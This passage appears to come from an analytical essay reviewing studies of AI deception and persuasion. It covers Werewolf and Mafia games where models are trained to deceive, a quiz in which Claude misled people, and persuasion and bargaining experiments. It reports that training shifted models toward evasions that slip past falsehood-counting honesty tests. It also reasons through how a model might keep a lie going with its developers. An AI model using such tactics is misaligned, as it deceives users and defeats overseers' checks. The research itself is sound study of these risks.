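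A plausible reason is that a detector can check any player's claim against the public record, such as last night's events, while a deceiver has to know what a particular listener will find suspicious. The model had practised on only one listener. He and colleagues suggest that training against more varied opponents may help, as practice with varied partners did in the cooking game Overcooked, but they did not test this.

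Imitation improved hiding against the unseen opponent by about 11 points. This suggests that a model can learn something general from records of other players' successful deception, even where it doesn't from practice against one opponent. Some of the gain probably came from basic competence, though, since imitation also cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17 to 5 per cent.

Reinforcement learning also changed how the model deceived. The share of speeches in which a hidden player accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 per cent, while plain false statements fell from 13 to 8 per cent. An accusation is harder to disprove than a factual claim. The same change appeared outside the games, in test conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. With further training, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, while evasions and half-truths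 rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed, but a test that counted only false statements would have shown an improvement in honesty.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had less success when they rewarded only winning. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A player can make a clever accusation and still lose, so the result of a game is weak evidence of how good any one remark was. He and colleagues may have avoided this problem by starting from a model already trained to imitate winners.

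A more specific reward worked better. In a short version of the game, Zhang and colleagues' model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and tries to protect him. The model chose an innocent player and earned its reward when the others voted for that player and spared the werewolf. Its success at moving votes to the chosen player rose by 28.7 per cent for a DeepSeek model, the best case, but by only 2.1 per cent for one of the Qwen models. So researchers do set deception as a task, contrary to the premise that nobody does, and training models on it works, though unevenly.

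The same study compared trained and untrained models using 178 ratings of complete nine-player games. Raters gave the trained model 2.70 out of 5 for influence and coordination, and the untrained one 1.54. The scores for playing like a human were closer, at 2.00 and 1.64, and that difference could be chance. These ratings are weak evidence about deception, because the model played on the villagers' side and the raters could see everyone's role and the villagers' private reasoning. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but one of its checks refers to an "evaluator model family", so a model may have supplied some of the scores.

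*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people at Mafia, another name for the game Werewolf. Copies of GPT-4o played 35 games, and transcripts of 28 games between people came from an earlier study. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts with the roles removed and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52 per cent of the AI transcripts and 59 per cent of the human ones. Random guesses would have done so in 38 and 40 per cent, respectively.

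Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but with so few games, a gap of 7 points could easily be luck. The AI players also had an advantage unrelated to skill. They were all copies of GPT-4o, so the mafia and the townspeople would have written alike. Their messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people, and a reader may find different clues in long messages than in short ones.

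None of these games pitted an AI deceiver against a person. They show that developers can train deception cheaply with an automatic reward. The results from He and colleagues give a specific reason to doubt that the skill would carry over to people, who differ from Gemma at least as much as Qwen3.8 does.

### Deceiving people in a quiz

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an online quiz with 1,242 Americans. Some answered ten questions alone. Others had a chat partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to talk them into one of two possible answers. The partner had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful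 human persuaders each won a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment.

| Partner's aim | Correct answers with the AI | Correct answers with a human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of answers right. Claude's deception lowered that by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' deception did. By the study's measure, deceptive persuasion succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time for Claude and 35.4 per cent for people, but these figures include wrong answers that quiz takers would have given anyway. Claude's advantage was larger for deception than for truthful persuasion, which succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time for Claude and 85.1 per cent for people.

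The trial measured skill directly, and its results are hard to reconcile with the view that models can't deceive people without practising on them. Claude was also willing to argue for wrong answers when instructed to. The source of its skill is less clear, because Anthropic has not published everything that went into the model's training. Outsiders can't tell how much of the skill came from written records, pleasing graders, or something else.

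Lying was also easy in the quiz because the questions were about things most people have no strong opinion on, such as who first swam the English Channel, and the rules banned looking anything up. People often fail to spot false claims even when they can check them. Claude beat ordinary participants who were hoping for a bonus, so the result doesn't show that it would beat professional con artists. About 91 per cent of the people talking to Claude realised it was an AI, and it still misled many of them.

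### Keeping a lie going

A model deceiving its developers about its own behaviour would have to keep a lie going for weeks with several people who talk to each other, whereas a false answer in a quiz has to convince one listener for about two minutes.

A lie quickly becomes harder to maintain as the number of conversations grows. Suppose a listener has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a problem in any one conversation, and that one person noticing is enough to expose the lie. If five colleagues have ten conversations each, the lie has only an 8 per cent chance of going undetected in all fifty (0.95⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require cutting the risk in each conversation to about 0.2 per cent. When the colleagues compare notes, they can also check ten pairs of accounts against each other.

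This calculation assumes that each conversation is an independent test, which may overstate the liar's chance of being caught. A colleague who believes the story might vouch for it to the others. A model that can read all its earlier conversations also has an advantage over a human liar, who has to remember what she told to whom. Without that access, a model might tell every colleague a different story.

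The little evidence there is suggests that deception becomes less effective over time. In the quiz trial, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with every question, while the humans' success stayed level. At that rate, the lead would be about 4 points by the tenth question. The figures combine truthful and deceptive persuasion, and Schoenegger and colleagues did not establish why the lead shrank. Quiz takers may have grown suspicious of a partner who was sometimes wrong, or tired of its longer messages.

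In Kao and colleagues' Mafia games, the detector named at least one AI mafia player in 31 per cent of transcripts after the first day of play, 51 per cent after the second, 69 per cent after the third and 78 per cent after the fourth. For human players, the figures were 46, 57, 74 and 63 per cent. On the fourth day, the detector named AI players more often than human ones, the reverse of the overall result, but those figures come from only nine AI games and eight human games. More talk seems to have made the deceivers easier to detect, although the rise is not purely an effect of time, because only the longer games reached a fourth day.

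Cicero negotiated with several people at once over whole games of Diplomacy, but its success depended on cooperation as well as any deception. No experiment described here has tested an AI's lie on a group of people who could question the AI repeatedly and compare what they had heard.

It is also harder to train a model to keep up a long lie than to tell a short one. The reward has to depend on whether the listener still believes the lie at the end, and it is hard to tell which of many remarks kept them believing it. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns, because the training became unstable. They attribute this to their weak training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

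## How models perform with real people

In the quiz trial, Claude competed against ordinary people who could earn a small bonus. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that matched models against much better persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

### Models against expert persuaders

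The first three experiments measured changes in political opinion as the 2025 persuasion study did. A person or a model argued for one of ten statements about British policy, and nobody told participants which it was. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the best models now available.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
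|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | a further 8 hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 1 week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

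The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so the AI was clearly ahead of every group. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten statements by vote. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned around £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how they did compared with the AI.

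None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly matched the AI. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, but even without that adjustment, no more people outperformed the AI than would be expected by chance. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups.

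The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Its 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. After a chat with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, although people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about their partner more highly.

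Most of the effect on opinions disappeared within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

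How much this decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election would gain little, but a fraudster only needs the victim to believe him until the money has left her account.

### Volume or skill

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, and those models lost their advantage.

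| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | 37 | – |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 5 | −4.1 points |

(The debaters' number of claims is an estimate, based on the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, after coaching.)

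The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect.

The AI may win through the volume of information it gives, without any special insight into people. The participants' ratings fit this. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7. Traditional social skills also seem to have made little difference. The human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts.

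The number of claims can't fully explain the results, though. The slowed AI made 12 claims, compared with the unrestricted AI's 37, and did about 4 points worse. If only the number of claims mattered, the debaters, who made about 5, should have done roughly 3 points worse than the slowed AI. They did just as well, so their claims must have been more effective on average, perhaps because they chose better ones. The slowed AI's messages also differed from the unrestricted AI's in length and delay, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of making fewer claims.

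The other reading gives more weight to the tie. The coached debaters were the most persuasive human group in the experiments. They had years of competition experience, had picked the topics, and had studied the AI that beat them. A general-purpose chatbot matched them even without its main advantage. That result is very hard to reconcile with the strong sceptical conclusion that a model without practice on people has no skill at influencing them.

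This is less of a problem for the weak version, because pretraining text contains plenty of skilled argument and a model could match good debaters by imitating them. At full speed, the AI outperformed every group and changed listeners' opinions, but this goes beyond the skill in its data only if making more points in the same time counts as a social skill.

The models had also received some help from people. Developers train commercial chatbots on human ratings, from which the models can learn tact and clarity even if nobody rates persuasion. The instruction to rely on information came from the 2025 persuasion study, which had compared several strategies on tens of thousands of people. The donation instructions came from similar research. But these instructions were only a few lines long, and the debaters could read the AI's instructions in the coaching tool too. A larger uncertainty is that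 the developers may also have trained the models on persuasion itself, and they don't publish enough to rule it out.

Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners' reactions would therefore provide very little signal for training a model to tell the truth.

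### A forecast about persuasion

In April 2025, before these experiments, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that models would not do this well at one kind of persuasion. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argued that in both areas, much of the remaining error is unavoidable and trained people are already near the limit.

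The new results do not meet that forecast's conditions. People lose nothing by changing their mind about a policy in a survey, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up £20 to charity, because people often donate willingly. In the quiz trial, Claude did talk people into answers that hurt their chances of a £10 bonus, but its human rivals had no training. The forecast also allows the humans to use simple tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did not even let their persuaders paste in prepared text.

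The results weaken the reasoning behind the forecast. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in general, Claude could not have raised donations three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people give up opinions and pennies easily but guard their real interests, so the limit is much lower there. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence. They could also point to the tie at human pace. They admit that their forecast is imprecise about how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, and slow typing might be another. But a fraudster using a model has no reason to slow it down.

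Critics attacked the forecast before most of this evidence existed. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it baseless and already on the way to being falsified. The post cites a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most debates when it had personal information about its opponents. That study has the same weakness as the opinion experiments, since losing a debate has no real consequences. The post also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases concern people's most basic interests, but the chatbot's part in them is hard to establish, and they include no comparison with a trained human.

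AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees for a more general reason. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which present judgments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. This prediction is about future systems, so experiments on today's models can't confirm or refute it.

A direct test would give people a sum of money they cared about and have models and trained persuaders try to talk them into using it badly. The researchers could refund the losses, but the experiment would be hard to justify because they would still have to deceive people about something important to them.

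### Passing for a person

Many frauds depend on pretending to be human, though persuasion alone doesn't. The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character.

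Longer conversations helped the judges only a little, if at all. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a second experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and an older Llama model 56 per cent, the same as Llama's rate in five-minute chats. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 17 per cent of the time, so they were trying to tell the difference.

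As with the persuasion instructions, people supplied the strategy, telling GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a basic instruction saying that it was in a Turing test, its success rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent. Judges tended to trust partners who made typing mistakes, didn't know things and answered bluntly, all of which a helpful chatbot normally avoids. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

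Models have done much worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 volunteers recorded short conversations with nine speech systems, and 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human or a machine. The systems passed as human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for those speaking Chinese. The systems made sense and remembered what the other speaker had said, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

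The judges in that test listened but could not ask questions. The systems, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the gap in voice quality may have narrowed since.

Passing for human is also a poor measure of influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their models down, participants rated them as more human-like but were less persuaded by them. In the quiz trial, most people knew they were talking to an AI, and many still believed what it said.

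### Bargaining

A negotiator needs to get something the other side would rather keep, so bargaining comes closer than an opinion survey to testing people's resistance. But the evidence on bargaining is weaker, because most studies compare groups of people with groups of models instead of having people bargain with models.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small OpenAI models with human negotiators over a sale in which any price near $230,000 suited both sides. People settled in the middle of the possible range. The models were worse than people at keeping a secret, and several of them, when selling, revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. People relied mainly on listening and sympathetic questions in 30 per cent of cases, while every model did so in less than 5 per cent. One model bluffed by inventing an alternative to the deal, as the car seller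 did with her imaginary second buyer, 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people.

The paper also criticises the models for opening too low as buyers, at the seller's minimum of $225,000. That is less obviously a mistake, since a buyer wants a low price. The models were small and cheap even when the study came out, so their lapses show little about what the best models can do now.

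In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models did about equally well overall in a trading game with several players, but they played differently. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models in that game made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. People also seemed to follow unwritten rules about fairness. As in the ultimatum game, a model that had learned to bargain only with other models would have no reason to know those rules.

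In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then haggled with each other in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

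In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some employees the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference.

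This result fits the idea that general ability carries over to bargaining, although Anthropic doesn't say how much negotiation either model had seen in training. It doesn't show how well Opus would bargain with a person, because the other side was always a model. People didn't notice when they got a worse deal, which is the most useful finding about them. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

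### When people do the persuading

Models have been much worse at dealing with customers who want something from them than they were in the persuasion experiments, where they had a fixed position and nothing to lose. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees and often tried to trick it.

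In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees persuaded the model to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other cubes at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

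Newer models and better tools made the second phase more successful, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a rule that the model must look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Honest customers got a competent shopkeeper. Dishonest ones still did well:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The model was ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.
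- During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, an employee said, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name that a colleague had suggested. The model believed this, and then announced that the colleague had won election as the actual chief executive.
- Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than their market value.

The AI chief executive was supposed to impose discipline, but it ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters quickly manipulated it too, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

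Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the model made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This is plausible, since human raters reward a chatbot for giving people what they ask for, and a customer asking for a discount looks much like any other user with a request. If so, feedback from people taught the model a social habit that is useful in a chat but loses money when it runs a shop. Nobody had trained the model to run a shop, so the failures don't show that training couldn't fix them.

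The shop results show that a model can be good at persuading people and still be easy to persuade. Resisting a trick requires noticing that the other person has a motive to lie, and the model running the shop often took customers at their word. The comparison is imperfect, because the shop's models were mostly weaker than those in the persuasion experiments and the customers had months to look for weaknesses. A human shopkeeper might also have struggled with customers who tried to ruin the business for fun.

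Andon Labs has since given models larger businesses to run. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes its shop Andon Market, where an agent called Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while human staff greet the customers. Bloomberg reported one of Luna's early mistakes in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a café where the AI in charge advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. So a model can interview real job applicants, but nobody has compared its hiring choices with a human manager's.

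### What nobody has tested

If the conversations were spoken, the AI would lose much of the advantage it gets from producing more text. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and few listeners would sit through six of them. A debater could say in about 20 seconds what took 95 seconds to type. Hackenburg and colleagues' experts might therefore have done better out loud, and canvassers, who normally work face to face, might have gained the most. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing, so a warm human voice may add less than people expect.

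Everyone in the persuasion experiments was talking to a stranger. People give more weight to friends, doctors and colleagues, whose advice they have tested over years, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than someone the listener knows well. People may also come to trust an AI in the same way if they use it every day. No experiment has followed such a relationship to see whether the AI's influence grows or whether its user learns when to ignore it. Of these tests, Project Vend came closest to a long working relationship, and there it was mainly the people who learned how to influence the model.

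The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a paid study, many people would close the window after the first message. The AI's lead was larger among people who disagreed with it at the start, but disagreeing with a policy is different from distrusting the speaker. An engineer deciding whether to give a model more access to her company's computers may know that it has a reason to mislead her. She can check its claims, ask a colleague or refuse to discuss it.
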